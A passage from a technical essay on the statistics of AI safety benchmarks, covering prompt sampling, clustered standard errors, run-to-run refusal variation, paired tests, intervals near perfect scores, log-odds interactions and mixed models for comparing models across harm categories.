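| Table | Mean square for models | Cell noise | F, these categories | Interaction mean square | F, categories like these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing table | 108 | 13.7 | 7.9 | 84 | 1.3 |
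| HELM Safety, six models | 159 | about 1.6 | about 100 | 100 | 1.6 |
| Aymara, 20 models | 1,069 | at most 60 | at least 18 | 166 | 6.4 |

The six models in the HELM table certainly differ on those five benchmarks, but the five results give little basis for predicting results on a sixth. The Aymara models differ by either standard. For a planned comparison of two of them, the threshold is 11 points if the claim extends to similar harms and about 7 points if it covers only Contreras's ten categories.

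Evaluators do not pick harm categories at random from a list of all possible harms, so treating the categories as random means assuming that untested harms resemble the tested ones. This assumption is hard to check. A company must make it to predict how a model will handle harms nobody has listed yet, but a regulator with a fixed list of prohibited uses does not need it.

### Clark's argument about words

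Psychologists long disputed the same issue. A typical experiment on reading compares how quickly people respond to two kinds of words, such as nouns and verbs. Researchers used to average over the words and test the difference against the variation between participants. In *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1973), the psychologist Herbert Clark objected that such a test supports a conclusion only about the particular words in the experiment. Twenty nouns might happen to be easier than twenty verbs, and testing more participants would only make that chance difference more statistically significant. An article in volume 27 of the Dutch journal *Tijdschrift voor Taalbeheersing* quotes Clark as saying that "almost everyone" had made this mistake.

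Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, describe Clark's remedy, a ratio called *quasi-F* or $F'$ that allows for variation between participants and between words together. Its lower bound is easy to calculate from two ordinary analyses, one treating participants as the random factor ($F_1$) and one treating words as the random factor ($F_2$):

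$$\min F' = \frac{F_1 F_2}{F_1 + F_2}$$

If $F_1$ and $F_2$ are both 6, with 1 and 20 degrees of freedom, each is significant with p = 0.02, but min $F'$ is only 3, with p = 0.09. Many researchers nonetheless came to accept a result whenever $F_1$ and $F_2$ were both significant. The blog post *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy* explains that both can be significant when the combined test is not, because each analysis leaves out one source of variation.

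In one reply to Clark, *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson (1976) simulated experiments in which the treatment had no effect. In extreme cases, $F_1$ and $F_2$ each produced false positives at ten or more times the intended rate, which supports Clark's diagnosis. But his remedies, $F'$ and min $F'$, were very conservative when the words differed little from one another or when the treatment affected all participants alike, so they could miss real effects.

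Raaijmakers, Schrijnemakers and Gremmen (1999), in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, objected that experimenters rarely choose words at random. They match the two sets of words for length and frequency, or use the same words in both conditions but show them to different people. When they do this carefully, differences between words no longer distort the comparison much, and $F_1$ is sufficient. But a narrow, carefully matched set of words supports only a narrow conclusion.

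In a safety benchmark, prompts take the place of words. Different categories contain different prompts, so Clark's criticism applies fully to the claim that models handle fraud better than privacy. Twenty models answering 25 fraud prompts produce 500 labels, but the evidence about fraud still comes from only 25 prompts. Comparisons between models are less exposed when all the models answer the same prompts, because a prompt's overall difficulty affects them all. Raaijmakers and colleagues had this situation in mind, but using the same prompts removes only part of the problem. One model may have trouble with a prompt that the others handle easily, and a different set of prompts would favour different models. Barr and colleagues found in simulations that analyses that allow for differences in overall difficulty, but not in the effect under study, can have "catastrophically high" false-positive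 rates.

### Three sources of variation within a cell

We can write the response of model $i$ to prompt $k$ on run $t$, within one harm category, as

$$y_{ikt} = m_i + \pi_k + (\alpha\pi)_{ik} + e_{ikt}$$

Here $m_i$ is the model's true score in the category. The term $\pi_k$ is how easy the prompt is for models in general, and $(\alpha\pi)_{ik}$ is how much easier or harder it is for this model. The last term, $e_{ikt}$, is run-to-run variation. Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so the same model may refuse a request on one run and comply on the next.

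With $n$ prompts and $r$ runs of each, the variance of the cell mean is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar y_i) = \frac{\sigma^2_\pi + \sigma^2_{\alpha\pi}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_e}{nr}$$

Adding prompts shrinks both fractions, while adding runs shrinks only the one on the right. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives the same result for tests of ability. In one of his examples, a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. Run-to-run variation makes up two-thirds of the variance, so running each question twice lowers the variance by a third, and further runs can lower it by at most two-thirds in total.

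Repeated runs help less if a model nearly always refuses some requests and nearly always answers others. Suppose that on 100 fraud prompts a model is always safe on 80, always unsafe on 12 and safe half the time on the other 8. Its true score on them is 84. The variance of a single label is 0.84 × 0.16, or 0.134, and run-to-run variation contributes only 0.08 × 0.25, or 0.02, of that. The standard error depends on the design as follows:

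| Design | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|
| 100 prompts, one run each | 3.7 |
| 100 prompts, ten runs each | 3.4 |
| 200 prompts of the same kind, one run each | 2.6 |
| 100 prompts, ten runs each, wrongly analysed as 1,000 prompts | 1.2 |

Using ten runs requires five times as many responses as doubling the number of prompts, and it improves precision much less. The last row treats every response as independent, which makes the standard error about a third of its proper size, so chance differences start to look significant. Barr and colleagues illustrate this mistake with a cat-food trial that measures 56 meals eaten by only seven cats. The extra meals give more information about those seven cats' tastes but none about other cats'.

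### Clustered standard errors

The simplest correction is to average the runs of each prompt and calculate the standard error from those $n$ averages. *Clustered standard errors* achieve the same thing and also work when the groups have different sizes. For $N$ responses, the formula that Miller gives amounts to

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_c D_c^2}$$

where $D_c$ is the sum, over all the responses in cluster $c$, of each label's difference from the overall mean. If responses to the same prompt tend to be all safe or all unsafe, their differences from the mean have the same sign and add up, so $D_c$ is large and the standard error grows. If they are unrelated, the differences partly cancel, and the result is close to the ordinary standard error. In the fraud example, the formula raises the mistaken 1.2 points to 3.4.

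Related questions can also form clusters. Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on two benchmarks. The clustered errors were 3.05 times as large on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, and 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which contains the same mathematics questions in many languages. Safety benchmarks that contain paraphrases or translations of a request, or put one request in several jailbreak templates, also need clustered standard errors, with all versions of a request in one cluster.

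*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a software library that does this by *bootstrapping*. The library draws clusters at random from the data, with replacement, keeping all the responses in each cluster together, and recalculates the mean. It repeats this many times and uses the spread of the recalculated means to get the confidence interval. It works from a table of individual results, with columns for the prompt, model, score and run.

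One run per prompt is enough to calculate a standard error, because the scatter between prompts in a single run already includes run-to-run variation. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a benchmark for help with cyberattacks, reports no error bars because it ran each model once, but the ordinary formula, with clustering for related tasks, would have given valid ones. A single run only prevents the analyst from separating run-to-run variation from the rest of the scatter.

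Evaluators should test a model at the *temperature* at which people will use it. Temperature is the setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each word. Lowering it can reduce run-to-run variation, but Miller shows that this may only turn it into variation between prompts. Suppose that at normal temperature a model responds safely to one prompt 60% of the time and to another 40% of the time. At temperature zero, it might always respond safely to the first and never to the second. The runs would then agree, but the difference between the prompts would be larger. Lowering the temperature may also shift the model's average score.

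### How often refusals change between runs

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025; revised October 2026) measured run-to-run variation directly. Larsen gave 876 harmful prompts to four small open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled every response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Across all 20 runs, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one label, depending on the model.

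Those figures combine changes of temperature with changes of seed. Over the five seeds, 5% to 12% of prompts changed label at temperature zero, where a model always picks the most probable next word, and 13% to 24% did at temperature 1. Some changes were only between refusal and partial compliance. When Larsen reduced the three labels to two, the average rate over all 20 runs fell from 24.9% to 17.8% if partial compliance counted as unsafe, and to 11.4% if it counted as safe. The judge also sometimes gave different labels to identical responses.

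The share of prompts whose label ever changes between runs overstates how much run-to-run variation affects an average score. Larsen's stability index, the average share of a prompt's runs that receive the prompt's most common label, gives a better estimate. With five runs per prompt, one minus this index is an upper limit on the run-to-run variance $\sigma^2_e$ of a refusal label. For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the limit is 0.015 at temperature zero and 0.074 at temperature 1. The total variance of a single label is about 0.164, since the model refused 79% of the time. Run-to-run variation is therefore at most about 9% of the total at temperature zero and 45% at temperature 1.

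Evaluators using different seeds could reach contradictory conclusions about the same model, as Larsen warns, if they score small harm categories or individual prompts. This is unlikely for an average over all 876 prompts. Even at temperature 1, the standard deviation of that average between runs is at most $\sqrt{0.074/876}$, or 0.9 points, because changes in opposite directions mostly cancel. For a harm category with 25 prompts, the same calculation gives up to 5.4 points. Variation on a single prompt also matters because an attacker can ask again. Larsen estimates that, among the prompts that ever drew full compliance from a model, the median number of attempts needed was two.

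Other measurements are consistent with this. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) repeated evaluations with fixed prompts and no deliberate randomness. Only 12% to 58% of responses were identical from run to run, because small rounding differences in the hardware can change a word and everything after it. Verdicts changed in only 1.0% to 4.3% of cases, and these changes nearly cancelled out, but the paper's measure of the gap between harmful and harmless prompts still moved by 0.01 to 0.06.

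*SkillSafetyBench* (2026) tested an agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, three times on the same 60 attacks. The attacks succeeded 25, 25 and 29 times, so the success rate had a standard deviation of 3.8 percentage points. The paper concludes that its aggregate results are reasonably robust to rerunning. That conclusion rests on only three runs and applies only to those 60 attacks. If the attacks are treated as a sample of others of the same kind, the standard error of the success rate is about 6.4 points.

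### What shared prompts are worth

Suppose two models answer the same 200 prompts. Model A is safe on 180 of them and model B on 170, so their scores are 90 and 85. Someone who has only these percentages must treat them as independent samples. The standard error of the gap is then 3.3 points and z, the gap divided by its standard error, is about 1.5 (p = 0.13). The individual labels contain more information:

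| | B safe | B unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safe | 165 | 15 | 180 |
| A unsafe | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 170 | 30 | 200 |

Models A and B got the same label on 180 of the 200 prompts, so the difference between them is zero on those prompts. It is +1 on 15 prompts and −1 on the other 5. The standard error of the mean of these 200 differences is 2.2 points, which raises z to about 2.3 (p = 0.02). With independent samples, we would need about 450 prompts per model for the same precision.

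The gain comes from the covariance term in the variance of a difference:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar y_A - \bar y_B) = \operatorname{Var}(\bar y_A) + \operatorname{Var}(\bar y_B) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(\bar y_A, \bar y_B)$$

When the same prompts are hard for both models, the covariance is positive and the difficulty $\pi_k$ cancels in the difference between their scores. Here the correlation between the two models' labels is 0.56. Miller calls the resulting reduction in variance "free" because it requires no extra responses.

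*McNemar's test* uses only the 20 prompts on which the models disagree. If A and B were equally safe, each would be equally likely to be the safe one on any of these prompts. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would then be the same as in 20 tosses of a fair coin, which is 4.1%. This exact p-value of 0.041 is larger than the approximate 0.02 and more trustworthy when disagreements are few.

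For more than two models, the analyst can add prompts to the analysis of variance as a factor nested within categories and use the model-by-prompt residual as the error term. Mixed models on the log-odds scale do the same for safe/unsafe labels. The F of 7.9 in the crossing table uses all the variance within cells as its error term, including variance from prompt difficulty that the models share. If the models tend to fail on the same prompts, the correct F is larger.

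Pairing also makes repeated runs more useful, because run-to-run variation is a larger share of the variance left after prompt difficulty cancels. If the run-to-run variance were 0.02 for each of A and B, as in the fraud example, it would account for two-fifths of the variance of their difference. Ten runs per prompt would then reduce the standard error of the gap from 2.2 to about 1.8 points, a larger proportional reduction than for a single model's score.

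Percentages cannot replace the paired labels, because the same two scores can give different values of z. Scores of 90 and 85 would also result if A alone were safe on 30 prompts and B alone on 20, which gives z = 1.4, or if A alone were safe on 10 and B alone on none, which gives z = 3.2. Chandrahas had only percentages when reanalysing the published scores of nine models on MMLU, a knowledge test with 14,042 questions. After a correction for all 36 pairwise comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. The smallest gap was 0.8 points, between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Treating their answers as independent gives z = 2.2, but a correlation of 0.5 would raise it to 3.1, which is significant even after the correction. The actual correlation cannot be checked because the individual answers are not public.

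### A matched and an unmatched evaluation

Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026) used both designs in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*. For their main corpus, trained annotators wrote 1,250 prompts. Each prompt went to only one model (289 to GPT-4 and 961 to GPT-5.1), and annotators rated the harm in each response. Hu and colleagues state that this corpus "does not support an unadjusted model comparison", because a model could look worse just from receiving more severe prompts.

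According to an appendix, however, they assigned the prompts to the models at random. In that case, severity would differ between the two sets only by chance, and an unadjusted comparison would be imprecise but not biased. Either way, no prompt has a response from both models, so prompt difficulty does not cancel out of the comparison. After adjustment for severity, 11.8% of GPT-4's responses and 11.2% of GPT-5.1's were harmful. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −3.7 to +5.1 percentage points, so the data are compatible with no difference, but also with one nearly half as large as the rates themselves.

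For a second evaluation, Hu and colleagues gave the same 600 public prompts to six models. Grok-4 gave harmful responses to 20.2% of them, and DeepSeek-V3.1, the next highest, to 15.5%. If these were independent samples, z would be 2.1 and p about 0.03, which would not be significant after correcting for all the comparisons between six models. Exact McNemar tests, which pair the responses by prompt, showed that Grok-4 differed from every other model, with p at most 0.0046 after such a correction. Pairing does not remove errors made by the GPT-5 grader, which labelled all the responses, including GPT-5's own.

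However, shared prompts make an average over all six models less precise. The grader rated the response as more harmful than the prompt in 5.9% of the 3,600 responses. Treating the responses as independent would give a confidence interval from about 5.1% to 6.7%. Hu and colleagues instead resampled whole prompts, each with its six responses, and obtained an interval from 4.5% to 7.4%, about as wide as 1,000 independent responses would give.

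## What changes when scores are percentages close to 0 or 100?

The chance variance of a safety score, $p(1-p)/n$, shrinks as the score approaches 0 or 100, which breaks the equal-variance assumption. With 25 prompts, the standard error is 10 points for a true score of 50, 6 points for 90 and 2 points for 99.

The ceiling also narrows real differences between models. For three categories in the Aymara evaluation, the binomial formula gives an upper limit for how much of the spread between models is chance:

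| Category | Mean | Standard deviation of the 20 scores | Chance, at most | Remainder, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 95.7 | 6.7 | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| Sexually explicit content | 60.0 | 24.9 | 9.1 | 23.2 |
| Privacy and impersonation | 24.3 | 11.4 | 9.0 | 6.9 |

(The last two columns do not sum to the one before them because they are standard deviations, and only variances add.) The two-way analysis pools all ten categories into one residual with a standard deviation of about 13 points. That is nearly twice the entire spread of the misinformation scores and about half the spread of the scores on sexually explicit content.

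### Saturated categories

A category is *saturated* when so many models score at or near 100 that it cannot separate them. Contreras reports that 12 of the 20 models scored 100 on misinformation, including Claude Haiku 3.5, which had the highest average, and the 19th-place model, which averaged 59.5.

No statistical method can rank twelve identical scores. Even the lowest misinformation score, 77.3, is hard to distinguish from a perfect one. It represents five unsafe responses out of 22, and an exact McNemar test against a model with none gives p = 0.06, before correcting for the choice of the lowest of 20 models.

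Stanford AIMS lists SimpleSafetyTests, which has 100 prompts, as saturated. A McNemar test can distinguish a model from one with a perfect score only if the weaker model gives at least six unsafe responses. Of the six models in the HELM table, only Grok-4, with a score of 92, is far enough below 100 to meet this condition.

Adding more prompts of the same easy kind is an inefficient remedy. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that 94% of the responses in a sample from the AILuminate benchmark were safe, most of them unambiguously. The variation was concentrated in the other 6%, which were borderline. Harder prompts would produce more borderline cases but would also change what the score measures.

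### What a perfect score leaves open

If a model gives 22 safe responses to 22 prompts, the estimated standard error of its score is zero, so the usual 95% confidence interval runs from 100% to 100%. Yet a model with a true unsafe rate of 5% would give 22 safe responses about a third of the time.

Clopper and Pearson's *exact* interval (1934) comes directly from such probabilities. Its lower limit is the true score at which the probability of 22 safe responses out of 22 is 2.5%. Solving $p^{22} = 0.025$ gives $p = 0.846$, so the data are compatible with an unsafe rate as high as 15%.

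The *Wilson* interval, from 1927, keeps the normal approximation but calculates the standard error differently. The usual method takes it from the observed score $\hat p$. Wilson's method tries every possible true score $p$, calculates the standard error that $p$ would imply, and keeps the values for which

$$\frac{|\hat p - p|}{\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}} \le 1.96$$

For a perfect score, the lower limit works out as $n/(n+1.96^2)$, or 85.1 with 22 prompts.

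| Safe responses | Score | Normal interval | Wilson interval | Exact interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 of 22 | 100 | 100 to 100 | 85.1 to 100 | 84.6 to 100 |
| 21 of 22 | 95.5 | 86.8 to 104.2 | 78.2 to 99.2 | 77.2 to 99.9 |
| 17 of 22 | 77.3 | 59.8 to 94.8 | 56.6 to 89.9 | 54.6 to 92.2 |

The normal 95% interval often misses the true score when that score is close to 100. A model with a true score of 98 will give 22 safe responses out of 22 about 64% of the time, and the interval then shrinks to the single point 100. It therefore contains the true score in only 36% of evaluations. For the same model, the Wilson interval contains it in 93% and the exact interval in 99%.

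Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) measured these failures over a wider range of scores in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. The usual interval relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which averages of many independent observations are roughly normally distributed. They simulated 80,000 small evaluations, with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions each and true scores drawn evenly from 0 to 100. The normal 95% intervals contained the true score 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer questions. Most of the simulated scores were well away from 0 and 100, so these averages understate the problem for safety scores near those limits.

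Bootstrap intervals were also too narrow. (Every resample of 22 identical labels is identical.) Clustered standard errors did not correct this in small evaluations with related questions. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson intervals for a single score and consider exact intervals wider than necessary. For comparisons and clustered data, they prefer Bayesian methods, which combine the data with a *prior*, a distribution that represents what is plausible before seeing the data.

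With a uniform prior, the Bayesian distribution of a model's true score after $s$ safe and $f$ unsafe responses is Beta$(1+s, 1+f)$. On misinformation, Claude Haiku 3.5 gave 22 safe responses out of 22, and Command R gave 20 out of 22. If we treat the responses as independent, comparing the two distributions gives an 88% probability that Haiku is the safer model in this category. That is suggestive but not conclusive, even though the models' overall averages are 34 points apart.

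A perfect score is informative only if it comes from many prompts. The upper limit of the exact interval for the unsafe rate falls below 1% only with at least 368 responses, all of them safe.

### An interaction can depend on the scale

Suppose a developer releases a new version of a model, and evaluators test both versions on two categories:

| | Fraud | Violence |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 50 | 90 |
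| New version | 80 | 97.3 |
| Gain in percentage points | 30 | 7.3 |
| Gain in log-odds | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Unsafe rate divided by | 2.5 | 3.7 |

Whether the update helped more with fraud or with violence depends on the scale. The *odds* of a safe response are the number of safe responses for each unsafe one. They rise from 1 to 4 on fraud and from 9 to 36 on violence, both a factor of four, so the gain in log-odds is the same. In percentage points, the gain on fraud is 23 points larger, but the unsafe rate falls by a larger factor on violence.

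Geoffrey Loftus described this problem in *On interpretation of interactions* (1978). Memory researchers measure the percentage of items people recall, but their theories are about the strength of memories, and equal changes in recall may not correspond to equal changes in strength. If the lines on a graph do not cross, stretching part of the scale can make an interaction appear or vanish. Crossing lines are safer evidence of an interaction, because stretching the scale never changes which of two scores is higher.

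Models can also be parallel in percentages but not in log-odds. In the parallel table of three models, model A leads C by 12 points in every category, so there is no interaction in percentages. In log-odds, its lead is 1.52 on violence (96 against 84) but only 0.60 on privacy (78 against 66). With 100 prompts per cell, the difference between these leads is 1.4 times its standard error, which is too small to tell whether the models are parallel in log-odds. In the crossing table, A is ahead of C on fraud and behind it on privacy on any scale.

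The interaction in the HELM table remains after the scores are converted to log-odds. GPT-5's odds are about 74 times Grok-4's on HarmBench, but about twice Grok-4's on BBQ and equal to them on XSTest. A ceiling effect therefore does not fully explain why the differences are concentrated in HarmBench.

In the Aymara evaluation, the models score close together on misinformation mostly because there is little room left below 100%, but they differ surprisingly little on privacy and impersonation, where they have more room. If the models differed by the same amounts in log-odds in every category, their spread in percentage points would be roughly proportional to $p(1-p)$. The non-chance spread on sexually explicit content is 23 points, so we would expect about 4 points on misinformation and 18 on privacy and impersonation. The actual spreads are about 5 and 7 points.

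Percentages are the right scale for estimating how many unsafe responses a change will prevent. If users send 10,000 requests in each category, the new version prevents 3,000 unsafe responses on fraud and about 730 on violence. The ratio of unsafe rates is more relevant when an attacker keeps trying. If attempts are independent, the expected number needed to get an unsafe response rises from 2 to 5 on fraud and from 10 to 37 on violence.

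Log-odds suit questions about the models themselves, such as whether one model's advantage is the same on easy and hard material. This assumes that a model's safety and a prompt's difficulty add up in log-odds, a convenient assumption that has to be checked. An analysis can test the interaction in log-odds and still report the differences in percentages.

### From the arcsine to logistic regression

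An older remedy is to transform the percentages and then run an ordinary analysis of variance. The *arcsine transformation* replaces each proportion $p$ with $\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, whose variance is about $1/(4n)$ for a cell of $n$ prompts, whatever the value of $p$. Cells with the same number of prompts then have roughly equal variance.

The ecologists David Warton and Francis Hui criticised the method in *The arcsine is asinine* (2011) because differences between arcsines have no natural meaning and logistic regression usually detects real effects in counts better. The transformation also introduces another scale, on which the gains in the two-version example are 0.32 on fraud and 0.16 on violence, so an interaction appears that was absent in log-odds. It stabilises the variance least well near 0 and 100, where safety scores most need it. With 22 prompts and a true score of 99.5, the actual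 variance is only about 40% of the intended $1/(4n)$.

*Logistic regression* works with the safe and unsafe counts instead of transformed percentages. For model $i$ and category $j$,

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \mu + \alpha_i + \beta_j + (\alpha\beta)_{ij}$$

The terms have the same roles as in the two-way analysis, but they now add up on the log-odds scale, so the fitted scores stay between 0 and 100. The software finds the values of the terms that make the observed counts most probable. This analysis does not assume equal variance, because the binomial distribution specifies how the variance changes with $p$.

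To test the interaction, the analyst fits the equation with and without $(\alpha\beta)_{ij}$ and compares how probable the data are under each version. If there is no interaction, twice the difference in log-probability approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with $(I-1)(J-1)$ degrees of freedom. The approximation is poor when many cells have few unsafe responses.

The exponential of a coefficient is an *odds ratio*. An odds ratio of 4 for a safe response means that the odds, not the score, are four times as high. In the example, this corresponds to a rise in the score from 50% to 80%, or from 90% to 97.3%.

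The choice of scale matters less when scores are further from 0 and 100. Messing analysed the sources of variation in scores on MMLU, a knowledge test on which the models averaged about 84% to 85%. Differences between questions were the largest source, accounting for 72% of the variation in an ordinary linear model and 71% in log-odds. The share due to the wording of instructions was small in both, although it rose from 2.7% in the linear model to 6.1% in log-odds.

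### A mixed model for models, categories and prompts

Logistic regression still treats every response as independent, although the models share prompts. A *mixed model* adds a random term for each prompt. Let $y_{ijk}$ be 1 if model $i$ responds safely to prompt $k$ in category $j$. Then

$$\log\frac{P(y_{ijk}=1)}{P(y_{ijk}=0)} = \mu + \alpha_i + \beta_j + (\alpha\beta)_{ij} + u_{jk}, \qquad u_{jk} \sim N(0, \sigma_u^2)$$

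The language models and harm categories are fixed effects. The term $u_{jk}$ represents how easy the prompt is for all the language models, and $\sigma_u$ is the standard deviation of prompt ease in log-odds. The statistical model treats the prompt effects as a sample from a normal distribution instead of estimating each one separately.

This equation has no term for prompts that are hard for only one model. If the evaluators ran each model several times on each prompt, they can add a second random term, $w_{ijk} \sim N(0, \sigma_w^2)$, for each combination of model and prompt. If they leave it out, they treat repeated responses to the same prompt as independent evidence about the difference between models. With only one run per prompt, safe/unsafe labels do not contain enough information to estimate $\sigma_w^2$.

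*Random intercepts* such as $u_{jk}$ are common in recent work. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) uses one for each prompt to analyse repeated runs on BBQ and another benchmark, SafetyBench. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses one for each scientific paper to compare human and AI reviewers. Its p-value for the difference in correctness between the best human reviewer and GPT-5.2 fell from 0.046 in a paired analysis to below 0.001 in the mixed model. The study attributes the drop to greater statistical power. But the mixed model has no term for a reviewer doing unusually well or badly on a particular paper, and leaving out this variation also makes p-values too small.

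Converting the results back to percentages requires care. If the log-odds of a safe response are 3 for a prompt of average ease, the model responds safely to that prompt 95% of the time. If $\sigma_u$ is 1.74, the model's average over all prompts is only about 89%, because hard prompts lower the score more than easy ones can raise it. The 89% is the figure to compare with an ordinary safety score, which is also an average over prompts.

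### Accuracy on a benchmark and beyond it

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues recommend mixed models for a related purpose in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026). They define *benchmark accuracy* as performance on a benchmark's fixed set of questions, and *generalized accuracy* as performance on all potential questions similar to those. The first treats prompts as a fixed factor and the second treats them as a random factor.

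In the earlier example of 100 fraud prompts, the standard error is 3.7 points if the prompts represent all similar fraud requests. If we care about just those 100 prompts, the only uncertainty comes from variation between runs, and the standard error is 1.4 points for a single run and about 0.4 for the average of ten.

Keller and colleagues tested 22 language models on three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. According to NIST's summary of the report, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The usual standard error is valid for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy. The mixed models gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy with narrower intervals.

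They also separated differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The models averaged about 83% on two reasoning tasks, one about small tables of data and one about logical fallacies. On the table task, the models answered each question more consistently than on the fallacy task, but their performance varied more between questions. In a safety evaluation, the table pattern would mean that a few harmful requests reliably succeed, while the fallacy pattern would mean that many succeed occasionally.

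The narrower intervals depend on additional assumptions, as NIST acknowledges. One is that prompt ease follows a normal distribution, with most prompts near the middle and few at the extremes. This is doubtful for safety prompts, because a language model may refuse most requests every time and answer a small group every time. Analysts should check whether data simulated from the fitted statistical model contain as many always-refused and always-answered prompts as the real data.

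### Ratings of severity

Some evaluators rate how harmful a response is, for instance from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful). Averaging these ratings assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. An *ordinal model* uses only their order. For a response with rating $Y$,

$$\log\frac{P(Y > c)}{P(Y \le c)} = \eta - \kappa_c, \qquad c = 1, 2, 3, 4$$

Here $\eta$ contains the effects of the model, category and prompt, and the four thresholds $\kappa_c$ can be any distance apart. The usual version assumes *proportional odds*, which means that changing the model multiplies the odds of exceeding every threshold by the same factor. The assumption fails if, for example, one model gives more harmful responses than another overall but fewer extremely harmful ones.

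Two red-teaming studies from the data company Appen used both kinds of statistical model. The first, *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Van Doren and Ford, 2025), collected 47,408 ratings of 2,904 responses from four language models that accept text and images. It fitted a logistic mixed model to whether a response was harmful, with random intercepts for prompts and annotators, and then an ordinal regression to the five-point ratings. Both analyses found significant differences between the language models and between prompts with and without images. The share of harmful responses, which is 100 minus the safety score, ranged from about 11% for Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 62% for Pixtral 12B.

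Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026), in *Same Model, Different Weakness*, gave the same 363 scenarios to four newer models in English and Mexican Spanish. Nine annotators per language produced 52,272 ratings. Their Bayesian analysis included random intercepts for prompts and annotators, and interactions between model, language and the presence of an image.

The standard deviation between prompts was 1.74 in log-odds, so a prompt one standard deviation harder than average multiplied the odds of a harmful response by about 5.7. Ford and colleagues conclude that the choice of prompt matters more than the choice of model. Their published contrasts support this, since the variance between prompts is about twice the variance between the four models.

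An overall odds ratio can mislead when the ratio differs between languages, as it does in the comparison of GPT-5 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Overall, the odds of a harmful response were 1.43 times as high for GPT-5. The ratio was 2.08 in English, where the harmful rates were 18.1% for GPT-5 and 11.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 0.98 in Spanish, where they were 11.2% and 11.4%.

Pixtral Large gave more harmful responses than Qwen Omni in English (50.5% against 31.2%) but fewer in Spanish (32.0% against 35.6%). Ford and colleagues point out that no single correction factor could predict one language's ranking from the other's. This is a crossing interaction, so switching between percentages and log-odds would not remove it.

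The reversal between the models, with Pixtral worse in English and Qwen worse in Spanish, is less certain than the published intervals suggest. Each response received nine ratings, and the statistical model has no random term for the response, so it treats those ratings as more independent than they are. If all nine always agreed, the Spanish comparison would rest on 726 responses per model, and the gap of 3.6 points would be about 1.5 times its standard error, ignoring the fact that the models share prompts. The English gap would still be more than seven times its standard error. It is therefore clear that Pixtral's disadvantage largely disappears in Spanish, but much less clear that Qwen is worse there.

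The odds ratios from the ordinal severity ratings are similar to those from the harmful/not harmful labels. Compared with Claude, Pixtral's odds ratio is 9.6 for the ratings and 11.6 for the labels, and Qwen's is 6.7 and 6.8. This is roughly consistent with proportional odds, though less so for Pixtral.

Ford and colleagues report that rates of harmful responses fell in three of four model families since the first study, including from 19.2% for GPT-4o to 14.7% for GPT-5. The older figure is for English only, while the newer one averages English and Spanish. Correcting this comparison doesn't require a mixed model. In English alone, the rate fell only from 19.2% to 18.1%, so most of the apparent improvement comes from adding Spanish.

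### When a cell has no unsafe responses

If all 22 responses in a cell are safe, the observed odds of a safe response are infinite, so a logistic regression with an interaction has no finite best-fitting coefficient for that cell. Software may still print a very large estimate with an enormous standard error, and the resulting p-value can make a model with a perfect score appear no different from any other. Twelve of the 20 misinformation cells in the Aymara evaluation would have this problem.

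Adding half a response to both the safe and unsafe counts keeps the log-odds finite when one count is 0. A model with 22 safe responses and 0 unsafe ones then has counts of 22.5 and 0.5, with log-odds of 3.8. A model with 100 safe responses and 0 unsafe ones has counts of 100.5 and 0.5, with log-odds of 5.3. The second model looks safer only because it answered more prompts. *Firth's method*, a penalised form of logistic regression from 1993, has the same effect in a single cell and also works in models with many terms.

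A Bayesian prior also keeps estimates finite. Ford and colleagues used a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 2 for each fixed effect, which gives little weight to effects larger than 4 on the log-odds scale. When a cell has no unsafe responses, the prior largely determines how far its estimate lies above those of the other cells, so the analyst should repeat the analysis with a wider and a narrower prior.

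If the categories represent a wider set, another option is to treat the interactions as random. The estimate for a cell with a perfect score then moves towards the value predicted from the model's scores in other categories and from other models' scores. This is reasonable when the prediction is accurate, but it can hide a real exception.

A category in which every model has a perfect score gives no information about which model is safer, so the analyst can leave it out of the logistic comparison. The published table should still include it, with the counts and a Wilson or exact interval for each model. An entry such as "22 of 22 safe, interval 85 to 100" is more useful than a log-odds estimate that depends mainly on the correction.

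## How do a judge's errors affect the comparison?

The interval of 85 to 100 for a model with 22 safe responses out of 22 allows for luck in the choice of prompts, but it assumes that the judge labelled all 22 correctly. A judge can miss an unsafe response or raise a false alarm about a safe one. Its *sensitivity* is the share of unsafe responses that it labels unsafe, and its *false-alarm rate* is the share of safe responses that it labels unsafe. If a model's true unsafe rate is $\theta$, then

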